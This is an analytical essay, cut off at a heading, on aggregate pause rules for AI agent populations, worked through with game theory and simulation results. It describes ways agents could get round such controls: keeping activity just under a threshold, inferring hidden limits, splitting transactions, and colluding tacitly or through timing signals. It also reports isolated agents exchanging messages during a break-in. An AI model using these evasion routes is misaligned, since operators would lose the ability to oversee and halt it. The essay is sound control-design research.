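# Tacit coordination among AI agents to stay under a population-wide pause limit

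## What a population-wide pause rule is and what it asks of each agent

A population-wide pause rule stops every agent in a population when their combined activity passes a set limit. AI agents are programs in which a language model plans a task, acts on it through software tools, checks the result and repeats the cycle. Organisations already use them to process documents, answer customers and write code, and some of the damage they could do depends on how many act at once. For example, fifty purchasing agents that each keep to their own spending cap can together commit a sum nobody approved. A rule on the total could catch this problem, which checks on individual agents miss.

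Such a rule also changes each agent's incentives. If every agent works at full speed, all of them stop, but if most of the others hold back, one agent can work at full speed and lose nothing. *Restraint* means doing less than one would without a limit, *free-riding* means relying on others' restraint while showing none, and *racing* means speeding up to get more done before the pause begins. Nobody appears to have tested AI agents under an actual aggregate pause rule to see which of these they choose. The evidence comes from related cases (game-theoretic models, experiments with people, pricing software, and trading halts on stock exchanges), each of which applies only in part.

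### The parts of the rule

Suppose 100 agents each do either 5 or 10 tasks an hour, and a rule pauses all of them when their total for an hour passes 600. If every agent does 5, the total is 500. Each agent that switches to 10 adds 5 more, so at most 20 can switch without triggering the pause. Whoever writes the rule must also decide what counts as activity, what kind of limit the 600 is, how soon the total becomes known, and whom the pause covers and for how long.

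Choosing what to count is harder than the example suggests. A rule could count tasks, calls to software tools, money, or the agents themselves. *Ecology of AI Agents* (2026), a theory of how populations of AI systems grow, counts only active systems that can help add more, and leaves out machines, processes and calls. The choice matters because agents can sometimes lower the count without lowering the harm. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) simulated colluding agents that split a $1.5 million transfer into orders small enough to pass every per-order cap, and the whole sum went through. When the software instead charged each order for the loss likely to remain after refunds and recovery, only $459,000 went through, however finely the agents split the transfer.

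The limit can take two forms. A *rate limit* caps combined activity per period, like the 600 tasks an hour, and resets each period, so unused capacity is lost. A *cumulative limit* caps total activity over time, so all the agents draw on a shared allowance. Suppose the 100 agents had 6,000 tasks between them before the pause. If they all work at 5 an hour, the allowance lasts 12 hours, and if they all work at 10, it lasts 6. Either way, each agent finishes 60 tasks. But if one agent works at 10 while the other 99 stay at 5, the fast one finishes about 119 tasks and each of the others loses less than one. Under a cumulative limit, then, an agent that works faster than the rest leaves fewer tasks for them, and one that works slower leaves more.

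The two forms overlap, because a rate limit is a cumulative limit within each period. If the count is live and the pause starts as soon as it passes 600, 100 agents at full speed stop after about 36 minutes, so an agent that expects this has a reason to hurry. The length of the period also matters because agents can spread their actions across several periods. In one of Mohammadi's tests, attackers who paced themselves across three periods got 72% of their campaign through, because the budget refilled each time.

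If the total only comes out at the end of the hour, the agents can do all 1,000 tasks, 400 over the limit, before anything stops them. Delay also means that agents adjusting to the published total are using an outdated number.

A fast agent loses 10 tasks in a one-hour pause. It could lose far more in an open-ended pause, which gives it a much stronger reason to hold back. An agent exempt from the pause doesn't have this reason, because it loses nothing when the total exceeds the limit.

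### Who proposes it, and whether anyone uses it

The proposals for AI agents borrow the term "circuit breaker" from financial markets. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) consider the possibility that general intelligence first appears in a network of weaker agents that trade skills. They propose keeping such agents inside a controlled market with automatic breakers. Suggested triggers include a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group of agents taking over an unusual share of resources, and the rate at which agents build new tools. The tiered response would range from raising transaction costs or throttling particular agents to "a full, system-wide pause on all non-essential agentic activity". Work would resume once overseers had classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it. They give no numbers, and several of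 the triggers concern sudden change or concentration, so a fixed limit on total activity is only one version of their proposal.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) come closer to the rule as defined here in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, written for the Australian government's industry department. They consider agents from different organisations that share a resource, such as a daily pool of API credits (prepaid use of an online service) or the water in a reservoir, and propose tiered responses, up to a system-wide pause, "when aggregate extraction thresholds are exceeded". They also propose that the operator monitor the whole population for correlated behaviour, such as shopping agents all switching to the cheapest seller at once and then all switching again, and pause or slow the agents when it appears.

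Reid and colleagues do not expect restraint to arise by itself. They argue that an organisation whose agents spare the shared resource is "quickly out-extracted" by those whose agents do not, so the controls must be rules that bind everyone. Their argument is about depleting a resource, but it plausibly extends to a pause, which, like depletion, affects careful and careless agents alike. They also point out that nobody could currently call a halt across the open internet. No single operator controls enough of it, no standards body has brought the operators together, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have for the interruption.

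More recent work mostly concerns how to set and enforce the limit. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) warns organisations against deciding how much total risk to accept "as if agents were independent", because agents that share a model, prompts or credentials can go wrong together. Mohammadi proposes refusing only the action that would take the total over the budget and leaving the rest of the fleet running.

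Few deployed systems have a population-wide pause rule. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes stop mechanisms at three companies, none of which is triggered by a population's total activity. At OpenAI, a monitoring system reads the agents' written reasoning and alerts staff when something looks dangerous. Staff then pause the activity unless they can identify a false alarm within 30 minutes. Anthropic has concentrated on testing whether AI monitors can spot sabotage at all. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells a switch that lets an operator halt anything from a single request to a whole company account.

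The nearest thing to a working aggregate pause rule comes from PolicyLayer, a vendor of controls for AI agents. PolicyLayer says its customers can pause every agent in their organisation by hand, or set an automatic pause for when spending runs at more than ten times its normal rate. According to the company, they can also set a "global" breaker, such as one that refuses all tool calls above 200 a minute until the rate falls. "Global" here means across tools, so the breaker works as an aggregate pause rule only where several agents share one policy. A pause that ends as soon as the rate drops also sets an agent back very little, so the agent has little reason to hold back.

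### A simulated fleet that ignores the limit

The only direct figures on how such a rule performs come from Mohammadi's simulation, in which fifty agents buy supplies for one company. Each agent has its own rate limit and may place orders of up to $50,000. The company tolerates $250,000 of unrecoverable loss per trading day. In calm periods, an agent proposes a purchase with probability 0.0005 at each tick, the simulation's unit of time. A price alert then reaches all fifty agents at once and raises the probability to 0.05 for 50 ticks.

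When each agent was checked separately, every purchase passed, but the fleet exceeded its loss tolerance in all 300 runs, with losses averaging 2.4 times the limit. Mohammadi also varied the fleet size while holding the tolerance fixed. No agent broke a rule at any size. The per-agent checks were safe with 10 agents, but losses reached 9.7 times the tolerance with 200 agents and 48 times with 1,000.

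A breaker that halts the whole fleet once observed losses reach the tolerance is effectively an aggregate pause rule. With instant observation, losses ended at 1.03 times the tolerance, slightly over because the breaker registers a loss only after the purchase has gone through. With a lag of 50 ticks, the length of the burst, losses ended at 2.2 times the tolerance, hardly better than the 2.4 times that the fifty-agent fleet reached with no breaker. Refusing purchases before they went through kept every run within the tolerance, and losses settled at about 0.48 times that limit. However, only 14% of the burst got through, and once the agents had used up the budget, later purchases had to wait for the next period.

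None of these agents was strategic. Each was as likely to propose a purchase when the total was near the limit as when it was zero. The figures therefore show how the pause rule performs when agents ignore it. Agents that rushed to buy as the total rose would probably give the lagged breaker a worse figure than 2.2, and agents that held back could make the breaker unnecessary.

### What the 100 agents could do

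Once the agents do respond to the limit, the running example has four broad outcomes.

| Outcome | What the agents do | Total for the hour |
|---|---|---|
| Equal restraint | All 100 work at 5 | 500, with room for 100 more tasks |
| Unequal restraint | 80 work at 5 and 20 at 10 | 600, with no room left |
| Racing | All 100 work at 10 | 1,000, or a little over 600 if the pause is immediate |
| Swinging | Most speed up after a low total and slow down after a high one | Above the limit in some hours, below it in others |

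Equal restraint is simple but wastes a sixth of the permitted work. Unequal restraint wastes none, but the rule doesn't specify which 20 agents can be fast, and the other 80 do half as much as they could. Taking turns, with each agent fast for one hour in five, would solve this if the agents could tell whose turn it was without communicating. Which outcome occurs depends on how bad a pause would be and on what each agent expects the others to do.

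Language-model agents can swing too, as Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) found in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*. Sixteen agents each had one job to place on one of two servers, and they could not exchange messages. The larger server could take six jobs a round and the smaller one two. In one set of runs with OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, the agents saw how many requests each server had received in the previous round. In all 12 groups, all 16 agents went to the larger server, the ten it rejected all moved to the smaller one, and the eight still waiting all moved back. When the experimenters hid the counts, rejected agents mostly tried the larger server again, and the groups finished sooner.

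This was not a pause rule, because a crowded server rejected some requests without stopping other agents, and the agents chose where to work, not how much. But it shows that publishing the total can synchronize the agents' behavior, even though a designer might have expected it to prevent this.

### Whether staying under the limit is good

Suppose the limit is 600 tasks an hour because a shared power line can carry no more. Then a total of 595 fulfils the rule's purpose, however the agents arrived at it, and never needing a pause is a success. The same would hold for a limit on the number of agents if collaboration between AI systems creates "a population threshold for takeoff", as the full title of *Ecology of AI Agents* claims, and the limit is safely below that threshold.

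Now suppose the 600 tasks don't matter in themselves, and the designer chose that number because unusual activity tends to accompany something harder to measure, such as a group of agents working around its safeguards. Agents that hold the total at 595 can then continue the dangerous activity indefinitely without triggering the rule. They behave exactly as they did in the first case, but here the count is only a proxy for the danger rather than the danger itself.

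Tomašev and colleagues have the second case in mind. They invoke Goodhart's Law, which says that a measure stops being informative once it becomes a target, and predict that advanced agents will keep just below any fixed threshold, for example by slowing bursts of transactions to avoid a breaker. They report no experiment testing this. Their example is also easier than the case at hand, because a single agent can keep its own transactions under a threshold that applies to it alone. Keeping a population's total just under 600 requires each agent to judge how much room the others will leave, so the worry applies to an aggregate limit only to the extent that the agents can coordinate.

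Tomašev and colleagues want the triggers to be hidden and changeable, and Reid and colleagues say that agents must not be able to see the trigger conditions. Hiding the limit makes sense when the count is a proxy. But when the limit marks the real danger, hiding it means that agents willing to hold back no longer know how far to do so. In the example, an agent that knows only that the limit is somewhere between 500 and 1,000 can stay at 5 to be safe, or it can go higher and help to find the limit by triggering a pause. A fixed limit may also not stay secret for long, because agents can work out roughly where it is from one pause at a total of 640 and one hour without a pause at 590.

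### Coordination without communication

*Tacit coordination* means that agents' choices come to fit together without communication or agreement. Reid and colleagues distinguish three kinds of collusion, in which agents' cooperation breaks the rules they operate under. Explicit collusion happens in open messages. In tacit collusion, agents settle on a shared strategy only by observing each other's actions. Steganographic collusion uses hidden messages, which agents can carry in word choice, the size of a bid or the timing of an action. Because timing can carry a message, the line between tacit coordination and communication is somewhat blurred under a pause rule. An agent that reads the hourly total and slows down is coordinating tacitly, while one that varies its pace to tell the others something is communicating, but the two could look much the same from outside.

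Agents that act alike because they were given the same instructions are not coordinating. If one developer writes "do 5 tasks an hour" into the prompts of all 100 agents, the total is 500 tasks an hour, but one person made the decision for all of them. Shared input can have a similar effect without anyone planning it. In public test records that Mohammadi analysed, a single malicious instruction planted where many agents would read it led 84% of them, on average, to take the same outside action, although they were working on different tasks.

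Copies of one model are harder to classify. They may choose alike because they reason alike, without being told to or considering one another. In the 100-agent example, copies that choose alike could easily all hold back equally or all race, but would have difficulty splitting into 20 fast and 80 slow agents, because identical agents would have to act differently. Ezaki and colleagues saw this difficulty in a later stage of their server experiment, when nine agents running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 had jobs left. Once the agents had learned that the larger server was working again after a failure, and had an explanation of how it could recover, all nine chose it in all 24 runs. They completed six jobs where eight were possible.

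All of this assumes that the agents cannot communicate, which designers cannot take for granted. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, and Axios reports that they worked together to do it. The research nonprofit METR reported in August 2026 that agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages during the incident. Agents with such a channel could agree on who works fast and who works slowly, and studies of agents that cannot communicate would then underestimate how well a population can control its total.

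## Theory of a single round: when holding back pays

Game theorists predict what self-interested agents will do by looking for an *equilibrium*, a set of choices from which no agent gains by changing its own choice alone. In a simple model of the 100 agents, each one wants only to finish as many of its own tasks as possible. It picks 5 or 10 tasks for the hour without knowing what the others pick. If the operator finds at the end of the hour that the total is above 600, a pause follows and every agent loses the same number of tasks, L. Working fast gains an agent 5 tasks, so its best choice depends on how much working fast raises its chance of losing L.

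### Two kinds of equilibrium

If all 100 agents work at 10, the total is 1,000. If one agent drops to 5, the total is still 995, so the pause comes anyway and that agent has given up 5 tasks for nothing. Racing is therefore an equilibrium, no matter how much work the pause prevents. The agents would escape it only if at least 80 of them slowed to 5 in the same hour.

An exact split, with 20 agents at 10 and 80 at 5, is also an equilibrium. The total is 600, so there is no pause. A fast agent that slows down just loses 5 tasks. A slow agent that speeds up pushes the total to 605. It gains 5 tasks but loses L, so it stays slow as long as L is more than 5.

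No other split is stable when L is more than 5. With fewer than 20 fast agents, a slow one can speed up at no risk, so equal restraint, with all 100 at 5, is not an equilibrium. With 21 fast agents, any of them would rather slow down and avert the pause. With 22 or more, no agent can avert the pause alone, so the remaining slow ones might as well speed up.

There are about 5 × 10²⁰ ways to choose the 20 fast agents, and nothing in the rule favours one over another. The agents also disagree about which is best, since each wants to be one of the 20 who free-ride on the other 80.

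Palfrey and Rosenthal (1984), in *Participation and the Provision of Discrete Public Goods*, analysed the general form of this problem, in which each member of a group decides whether to make a fixed contribution and everyone benefits if enough do. Here the contribution is 5 forgone tasks, the benefit is an hour without a pause, and the number of contributors needed is 80. They found that having exactly the efficient number of contributors is always an equilibrium. They also compared rules with and without a refund for contributors when the effort fails. An aggregate pause rule gives no refund, because agents that held back still lose their 5 tasks if the hour ends in a pause. When players choose at random, each equilibrium without a refund has a counterpart with a refund in which more people contribute on average. An operator could imitate a refund by letting agents that held back resume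 first, but it would have to count each agent's work separately.

Part of the difficulty is that agents can choose between only two speeds. If they could pick any speed, the example would resemble the Nash demand game, in which players each claim part of a fixed sum and all get nothing if the claims exceed it. Every set of claims that exactly uses up the sum is an equilibrium, so there are infinitely many. Only one is an equal split, at 6 tasks an hour each, and an agent that knows both the limit and the number of agents can find it alone by dividing 600 by 100. Racing also remains an equilibrium, because if the others' claims already exceed 600, no single agent can bring the total back under the limit by slowing down.

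### The chance of being decisive

Agents that can't tell whose turn it is to be fast have to leave the split to chance. If each independently picks 10 with probability 0.2, 20 agents are fast on average, but the number typically varies by about 4 in either direction, and the total passes 600 in about 44% of hours.

An agent is *decisive* when its own choice determines whether the total passes the limit. For that, exactly 20 of the other 99 must be fast, and the probability is

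(99 choose 20) × 0.2²⁰ × 0.8⁷⁹ ≈ 0.099.

In the other 90% of hours, this agent's choice doesn't affect whether there is a pause. Speeding up therefore gains 5 tasks for certain and loses L tasks about one time in ten. Holding back is worthwhile only if 0.099 × L is at least 5, so the pause has to prevent the agent from completing about 50 tasks. That is a five-hour pause for an agent that would otherwise work at full speed. A one-hour pause, which loses 10 tasks, would be enough to keep an exact split in place but is far too short here.

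The chance of being decisive is greatest when each agent holds back with probability 79/99, or just under 0.8, so the example is already close to the best case. Identical agents who cannot assign themselves roles all use the same strategy. If a pause would lose each agent less than about 50 tasks, the only equilibrium with a shared strategy is for everyone to race. *Group size and collective action in a binary contribution game* (Nöldeke and Peña, 2020) works out the general case.

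A larger loss from the pause restrains agents better, up to a point. If L is 100, there is an equilibrium in which each agent goes fast about 16% of the time. The total then averages about 579 and passes the limit in about 10% of hours. There is a second equilibrium at about 25%, but Nöldeke and Peña point out that equilibria of this sort are unstable. If agents expect one another to go fast more often than that, each is less likely to be decisive, so going fast becomes the better choice and restraint breaks down. At 30%, an agent is decisive in less than 1% of hours, and L would have to be about 580 tasks to deter it from going fast. The same rule can therefore lead to mostly restraint or to every agent always going fast, depending on what the agents expect of one another at the start.

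### Larger populations

The variation in how many agents go fast grows with the square root of the population, so in a larger population the number is less likely to land exactly on the limit. If the limit stays at 6 tasks an hour per agent and a fifth of the agents go fast, an agent's chance of being decisive in a population of n is close to 1/√n, and the pause has to prevent about 5√n tasks for holding back to be worthwhile.

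| Agents | Limit per hour | Chance of being decisive | Cost at which the pause deters | Length of such a pause at 10 tasks an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 600 | 9.9% | 50 tasks | 5 hours |
| 10,000 | 60,000 | 1.0% | 501 tasks | 50 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 6,000,000 | 0.1% | 5,013 tasks | 3 weeks |

A pause that loses a fixed number of tasks therefore stops supporting random restraint once there are too many agents. If it loses 100 tasks, the limit is about 400 agents. Palfrey and Rosenthal found more generally that equilibria in which players choose at random "disappear" as the number of players grows. The exact splits remain equilibria at any size, but the agents still have no way to find one.

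The problem remains even if the limit rises with the number of agents. Nöldeke and Peña hold the required number of contributors fixed while the group grows. In the example, the limit would rise by 10 tasks for each agent added, enough for that agent to work at full speed, so the number who had to hold back would stay at 80. Even then, the best equilibrium in which all agents use the same strategy is less likely to succeed in a larger group, because each agent relies more on the others. The difficulty also isn't specific to task limits. *Pivotal Players and the Characterization of Influence* derives a ceiling on how many players can each shift the probability of a collective outcome by more than a given amount, and the ceiling doesn't rise with the number of players.

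The result depends, however, on the number of independent decisions, which can be much smaller than the number of agents. Say ten companies run ten agents each, and each company sets one speed for all its agents. The limit is passed when three or more companies go fast. If each does so with probability 0.2, a company is decisive in about 30% of hours, and holding back is worthwhile if a pause would lose each agent at least about 17 tasks, rather than 50. This helps only if someone decides for the whole group. When agents only tend to choose alike, as copies of one model might, the number going fast varies more, and each agent is usually decisive less often than the table shows.

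### Penalties that fall on the whole group

An aggregate pause rule punishes everyone for a total that only some of them caused. Economists have studied such penalties in settings where a regulator or employer can observe only the combined result. In *Moral Hazard in Teams*, Holmström (1982) considered a team whose output depends on everyone's effort. Nobody can see how hard any individual works, so pay can depend only on the team's output. He showed that if the members always divide the whole output among themselves, no way of dividing it makes the best level of effort an equilibrium.

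Border (2004) explains the reasoning in lecture notes also titled *Moral hazard in teams*. If one member slacks and output falls slightly, nobody knows who did it, so everyone's pay must fall by enough to deter that person. For a team of 100, the pay cuts must total about 100 times the lost output. But a team that always divides all its output among its members can cut total pay only by the amount lost. The solution is to let some of the output go to waste. For example, the team can pay each member more than enough to make up for their effort if output reaches the target, and pay nobody if it falls short.

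A pause works in the same way, since the tasks that agents lose during it don't go to anyone else. But the target in Holmström's pay scheme is exactly what the team produces when everyone does their part, so every member is decisive. In the example, 100 agents at 5 each produce 500, well below the limit of 600, and no single agent is decisive.

An operator could close the gap by lowering the limit to 500. Full restraint would then be an equilibrium whenever each agent would lose more than 5 tasks in a pause, and nobody would have to work out which 20 agents may be fast. But 100 tasks an hour of capacity would go unused, and one agent going fast by mistake would trigger a pause. If each agent goes fast by accident 1% of the time, the total passes 500 in 63% of hours. The loss from a pause must then be about 14 tasks per agent to deter an agent from going fast deliberately. With 1,000 agents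 and a limit of 5,000, accidents are so common that the loss would have to be over 100,000 tasks per agent. Attitudes to risk also matter. *Moral Hazard in Risk-Averse Teams* (Rasmusen, 1987) showed that Holmström's solution does not generally work for people who dislike risk.

Segerson's *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control* (conference paper 1985, journal version 1988) applied a similar idea to farms whose run-off drains into one stream. The regulator can measure the pollution in the stream but not each farm's contribution, and the weather also affects the reading. Segerson proposed charging every farm according to the stream's total pollution, by one of two methods or a mixture of both.

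One method is to charge a fixed penalty whenever pollution exceeds a target. The penalty should equal the cost of a little more restraint divided by the resulting increase in the chance of staying under the target. In the example, a little more restraint gives up 5 tasks and raises that chance by 0.099, so the penalty is the same 50 tasks as before. Segerson notes that setting such penalties takes a lot of information, including each polluter's costs and its effect on the likely total. In the example, this effect also depends on what the other agents are expected to do.

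The other method is a charge that grows with the excess, together with a credit when the total is below the target. A pause could impose the charge by lasting longer the further the total is above 600. Suppose each task over the limit makes every agent lose slightly more than one task, or a little over six minutes of work at full speed. An agent that slows from 10 tasks to 5 then gives up 5 tasks but avoids losing more than 5, as long as the total would otherwise be at least 5 above the limit. Racing is no longer an equilibrium, because an agent does better by slowing down even when everyone else is fast. The charge per task over the limit also doesn't have to rise with the population.

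This is probably the most useful result here for anyone designing a pause rule, but the graded pause has drawbacks. If all 100 agents raced, the total would be 400 over the limit, and each would be paused for about 40 hours. If all 10,000 agents in a larger population raced, the pause would last over five months. Few operators would carry that out, and an agent that doesn't believe the threat has no reason to slow down. The pause is also as long for agents that held back as for those that raced. Segerson acknowledges the same weakness in a scheme of penalties alone, which cannot compensate "good" polluters.

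Segerson showed that the right level of restraint is an equilibrium when polluters are risk-neutral, but did not show that it is the only one. Segerson and Wu (2006) later found that whether it is the only equilibrium depends on how the regulator designs the tax and whether it can apply the tax retroactively.

A milder response that only slowed everyone down would deter much less. Suppose each agent requests a speed and the operator scales back all requests when they total more than 600. If every agent starts at 6, one that asks for slightly more gets almost all of the increase and bears only a hundredth of the resulting loss. The agent gains by asking for more unless each task over the limit destroys at least 99 tasks across the group, much as one would expect from Holmström's argument.

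### When nobody knows the limit

These calculations all assume that the agents know where the limit is. *Equilibrium solutions for resource dilemmas* (Rapoport and Suleiman, 1992) studies a game in which players request units from a common pool without communicating or knowing its exact size. They know only that every size within a certain range is equally likely. If the total requested fits within the pool, everyone gets what they asked for, and otherwise nobody gets anything. *Common pool resource dilemmas under uncertainty* (Budescu, Rapoport and Suleiman, 1995) extends the solution to players with different attitudes to risk and to requests made one after another, and tests it on groups of five people.

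*The Effect of Environmental Uncertainty on the Tragedy of the Commons* (Aflaki, 2010) restates the solution for simultaneous requests. If the range of possible pool sizes is wide enough and the players are risk-neutral, each of n players requests the highest possible size divided by n + 1. This request does not depend on the lowest possible size.

Suppose the limit for the 100 agents can be anywhere from 500 to 700, still averaging 600, and each agent can choose any speed. Each then chooses 700/101, or about 6.9 tasks an hour. The total is 693, which exceeds the limit in about 97% of hours. Agents finish about a quarter of a task an hour on average, although all of them could have safely finished 5. If the limit could be anywhere from 500 to 1,000, each would choose 9.9, which is almost the same as racing.

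Uncertainty about the limit has this effect because it spreads the risk of a pause over many possible totals. If everyone knows the limit is 500 and the total is already 500, one more task is certain to trigger a pause. If the limit could be anywhere from 500 to 700, one more task raises the chance of a pause by only 1 in 200. That risk deters an agent only if it would lose at least 200 tasks in a pause, which is the width of the range. In Rapoport and Suleiman's game, a player loses only what it requested in that round when the group exceeds the limit, about 5 tasks here. If the range widens in proportion to the population, so does the loss needed to deter an agent, which makes uncertainty about the limit worse for large populations than uncertainty about the other agents. With 10,000 agents and a limit between 50,000 and 70,000, each agent would have to stand to lose at least 20,000 tasks.

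Disliking risk reduces requests surprisingly little in a group this size. In Budescu and colleagues' version, a player values a gain of z as z raised to some power, and a power below 1 means the player dislikes risk. With a power of one half, which is fairly cautious, each agent asks for 6.86 tasks instead of 6.93.

*Private provision of a discrete public good with uncertain cost* reaches a similar conclusion for contributions. The best equilibria provide the good efficiently when the required amount is certain, but uncertainty about that amount often leads people to contribute too little in every equilibrium. For some distributions, arbitrarily little uncertainty is enough to cause this.

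These results weaken the case for hiding a limit that marks a real danger, but they assume that the agents know the range and how likely each value is. Aflaki also considers players who don't know the probabilities and dislike that ignorance. More of this uncertainty can make them take less, because they give more weight to the bad possibilities. An operator that reveals nothing about the limit might therefore get more restraint than one that announces a range, but only if the agents share this dislike of unknown probabilities. The theory doesn't establish whether language-model agents do, so that would need to be tested.

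### Racing for a shared allowance

Under a cumulative limit, the pause eventually comes however fast the agents work. If the agents share 6,000 tasks, a lone fast agent finishes about 119, compared with 60 each when all agents work at the same speed.

Going fast is also the better choice when everyone else does. A lone slow agent among 99 fast ones finishes only about 30 tasks before the allowance runs out. So an agent nearly doubles its output by working at 10, whatever the others do. It doesn't need to guess how many will hold back or whether its own choice will be decisive. A harsher pause doesn't encourage restraint much either, because one agent holding back delays the pause by only a few minutes.

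Racing does the agents little harm if working faster has no drawbacks, since they do the same work in half the time. But suppose that working at 10 uses extra computing power and causes more errors, so that each task is worth only 80% as much. If everyone races, each agent ends up with the equivalent of 48 tasks instead of 60. A lone fast agent still gets the equivalent of 95, while a lone slow agent among fast ones gets 30. Each agent therefore does better by racing until speed destroys about half the value of each task. At that point, the agents together lose half of what the allowance could have given them. Fishing fleets that share a total catch quota face the same choice.

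In theory, users who draw down a shared resource over time don't always race to use it. *Time and uncertainty in resource dilemmas* models a resource that collapses irreversibly if its stock falls below a threshold. When the users know the threshold, the only equilibrium in which they all behave alike is also the best use of the resource, and the resource survives. In that model, users gain from restraint because the resource lasts. Agents with a fixed allowance of tasks have no such gain, because an agent that stops to keep the total under 6,000 gives up its remaining work just as it would in a pause.

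A rate limit can set off the same race within each period if the operator counts tasks as they happen. If the pause ends at the start of the next hour, agents that all go fast finish about 6 tasks each before the pause starts, more than the 5 each would have finished under equal restraint. A pause this short caps output but gives the agents no reason to hold back. The operator has to extend the pause into later hours to give them a reason, because they then lose work they would otherwise have been allowed to do.

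## Theory of repeated rounds when agents see only the total

Agents under a pause rule would usually face it hour after hour. An agent that uses too much of the shared limit in one hour can be worse off later if the others respond by holding back less. Economists use this idea to explain how rival sellers can keep prices high without a contract, and their models apply fairly directly to agents that see only the population's total.

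### Weighing a gain now against later losses

Suppose all 100 agents start at 5 tasks an hour and see the exact total at the end of each hour. Each plans to stay at 5 while the total is 500, and to switch permanently to 10 if the total goes higher. An agent that speeds up finishes 10 tasks that hour instead of 5, but afterward every agent works at 10 and pauses follow. Say the pauses reduce each agent's average to 2 tasks an hour.

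Whether speeding up pays depends on the *discount factor*, δ, which is the weight an agent puts on a task next hour compared with a task now. If δ is 0.9, a task next hour counts as 0.9 of a task, and a task the hour after that as 0.81. The discount factor also covers the chance that there is no next hour. An agent with a 10% chance of finishing its job within the hour has a δ of at most 0.9. Restraint is the better choice if

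gain now ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × loss in each later hour.

Here the gain is 5 tasks and the later loss is 3 tasks an hour, so δ must be at least 0.625. An agent with an even chance of finishing its job within the hour would speed up.

In a single round, equal restraint failed because one agent could use the spare room under the limit at no risk. Repetition can fix this because the others can react to a total of 505, even though it triggers no pause. Taking turns can also work if the agents share a signal for whose turn it is. Makers of high-voltage switchgear once used the phases of the moon to decide who would bid low, and agents could use a clock in the same way.

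Racing in every hour is still an equilibrium. By the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain any outcome that all of them prefer to a single-round equilibrium. Repetition therefore allows restraint but does not make it likely, and agents that cannot communicate still have to settle on the same plan.

A large number of agents doesn't by itself rule out restraint. *Self-enforcing collusion in large dynamic markets* (1984) shows that the folk theorem can still hold as the number of sellers grows, if demand grows at the same rate and prices meet a further condition. The closest equivalent here is a pause limit that rises with the population. A large population becomes a much bigger problem when the total is noisy.

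### Green and Porter's price wars

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) models sellers who cannot see one another's output. Each decides how much of an identical product to sell. The market price depends on their combined output and on random changes in demand, which the sellers can't observe directly. A low price could therefore mean that somebody sold too much or that demand was weak.

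The sellers begin by restricting output to keep the price high. If the market price falls below a trigger price, they all switch to the amounts they would sell in a single-round equilibrium. This price war lasts T − 1 periods, whatever happens to prices in the meantime. The sellers then restrict output again until the price next falls below the trigger.

Let r be a seller's expected profit in a restrained period, w its expected profit in a period of price war, and F the chance that the price falls below the trigger in a restrained period. The seller's expected profit over all periods, with later ones discounted, is

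V = w/(1 − δ) + (r − w)/(1 − δ + (δ − δᵀ)F).

The first term is what the seller would earn if the price war never ended. The second is what restraint adds, and it shrinks when price wars become more frequent or longer. A seller that exceeds its share raises its own r, but it also raises F. In equilibrium, these effects cancel out for a slight increase in sales, so no seller wants to sell slightly more.

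Nobody cheats in this equilibrium, so every price war is a false alarm. The sellers know this but still start price wars, because if they ignored low prices, each would have a reason to sell more. In one of Green and Porter's examples, the price has a 2.5% chance of falling below the trigger in any week when the sellers are limiting their output, and a price war lasts ten weeks. The sellers therefore have about one price war a year and spend a fifth of their time in price wars.

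Those figures roughly match Porter's estimates for a cartel of American railways in the 1880s. But the cartel is weaker evidence for restraint based on the total alone, because it also collected each member's market share (Sannikov and Skrzypacz, 2007, *Impossibility of Collusion under Imperfect Monitoring with Flexible Production*).

### The pause as a ready-made price war

An aggregate pause rule has the same structure as Green and Porter's model, with the limit as the trigger and the pause in place of the price war. *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* (Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti, 1986) showed that sellers in that model need only two levels of output to do as well as any symmetric scheme allows, so a rule that only switches between work and pause is not obviously too crude.

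Green and Porter thought that sellers would probably need an explicit agreement on what triggers a price war and how long it lasts, because tacit coordination on something so complicated seemed unlikely. A pause rule also spares the agents this hardest part of coordinating, because the operator announces the trigger and the length of the pause and carries it out. Unlike pricing algorithms, the agents don't have to invent a punishment or trust one another to impose it.

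Sellers would choose the trigger and length of a price war to maximise their own profits, and would let output rise somewhat above the monopoly level to make price wars rarer or shorter. An operator would instead set the limit according to the harm it wants to prevent, and can make the pause longer than agents would choose.

A price war and a pause both hurt those who held back along with everyone else, but a pause hurts them more, because a paused agent finishes nothing while a seller in a price war still earns its single-round profit. Agents also gain less from holding back than sellers do, since they gain only by avoiding pauses, while sellers get higher prices in every normal period. If noise causes pauses anyway, the agents' gain can be very small.

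### How much a pause deters when the total is noisy

An agent may finish more or fewer tasks than it intended, because some jobs take longer than others and failed steps need repeating. Suppose each agent's hourly count varies independently with a standard deviation of 4. The total for 100 agents then has a standard deviation of 4 × √100, or 40. If 88 agents aim for 5 tasks an hour and 12 aim for 10, the expected total is 560, which is 40 below the limit, and this variation alone causes a pause in about 16% of hours.

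If one of the slow agents speeds up, it adds 5 tasks. When the expected total is one standard deviation below the limit, each extra task raises the chance of a pause by about 0.6 percentage points, so 5 tasks raise it by about 3 points. The agent gains 5 tasks for certain, so the pause must cost it about 5/0.03, or 165 tasks, to deter it. (Treating the 5 tasks as a single jump gives 3.2 points and 156 tasks.)

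An agent doing 5 tasks an hour needs 33 hours to finish 165 tasks. But a 33-hour pause would make it lose far fewer than 165 tasks, because it would have lost much of that time to other pauses anyway. With a 16% chance of a pause each hour, the agent expects to work only about 6 hours before the next one and finish about 32 tasks. Even a permanent shutdown would prevent only those 32 tasks, so no pause is long enough to deter this agent.

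An agent that goes from 5 to 10 doubles its output while it can keep working. If its work ends permanently at the first pause, speeding up raises its expected total output unless it at least doubles the hourly chance of a pause. Here, speeding up raises that chance only from 15.9% to 19.1%.

If the agents stayed further below the limit, one agent's 5 extra tasks would raise the risk of a pause by a larger proportion, but the expected total would have to be about 218 tasks below the limit before they doubled it. At that distance, noise would trigger a pause about once in 4,500 years, and agents would hold back only if they cared about work that far ahead.

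### Why large populations make it worse

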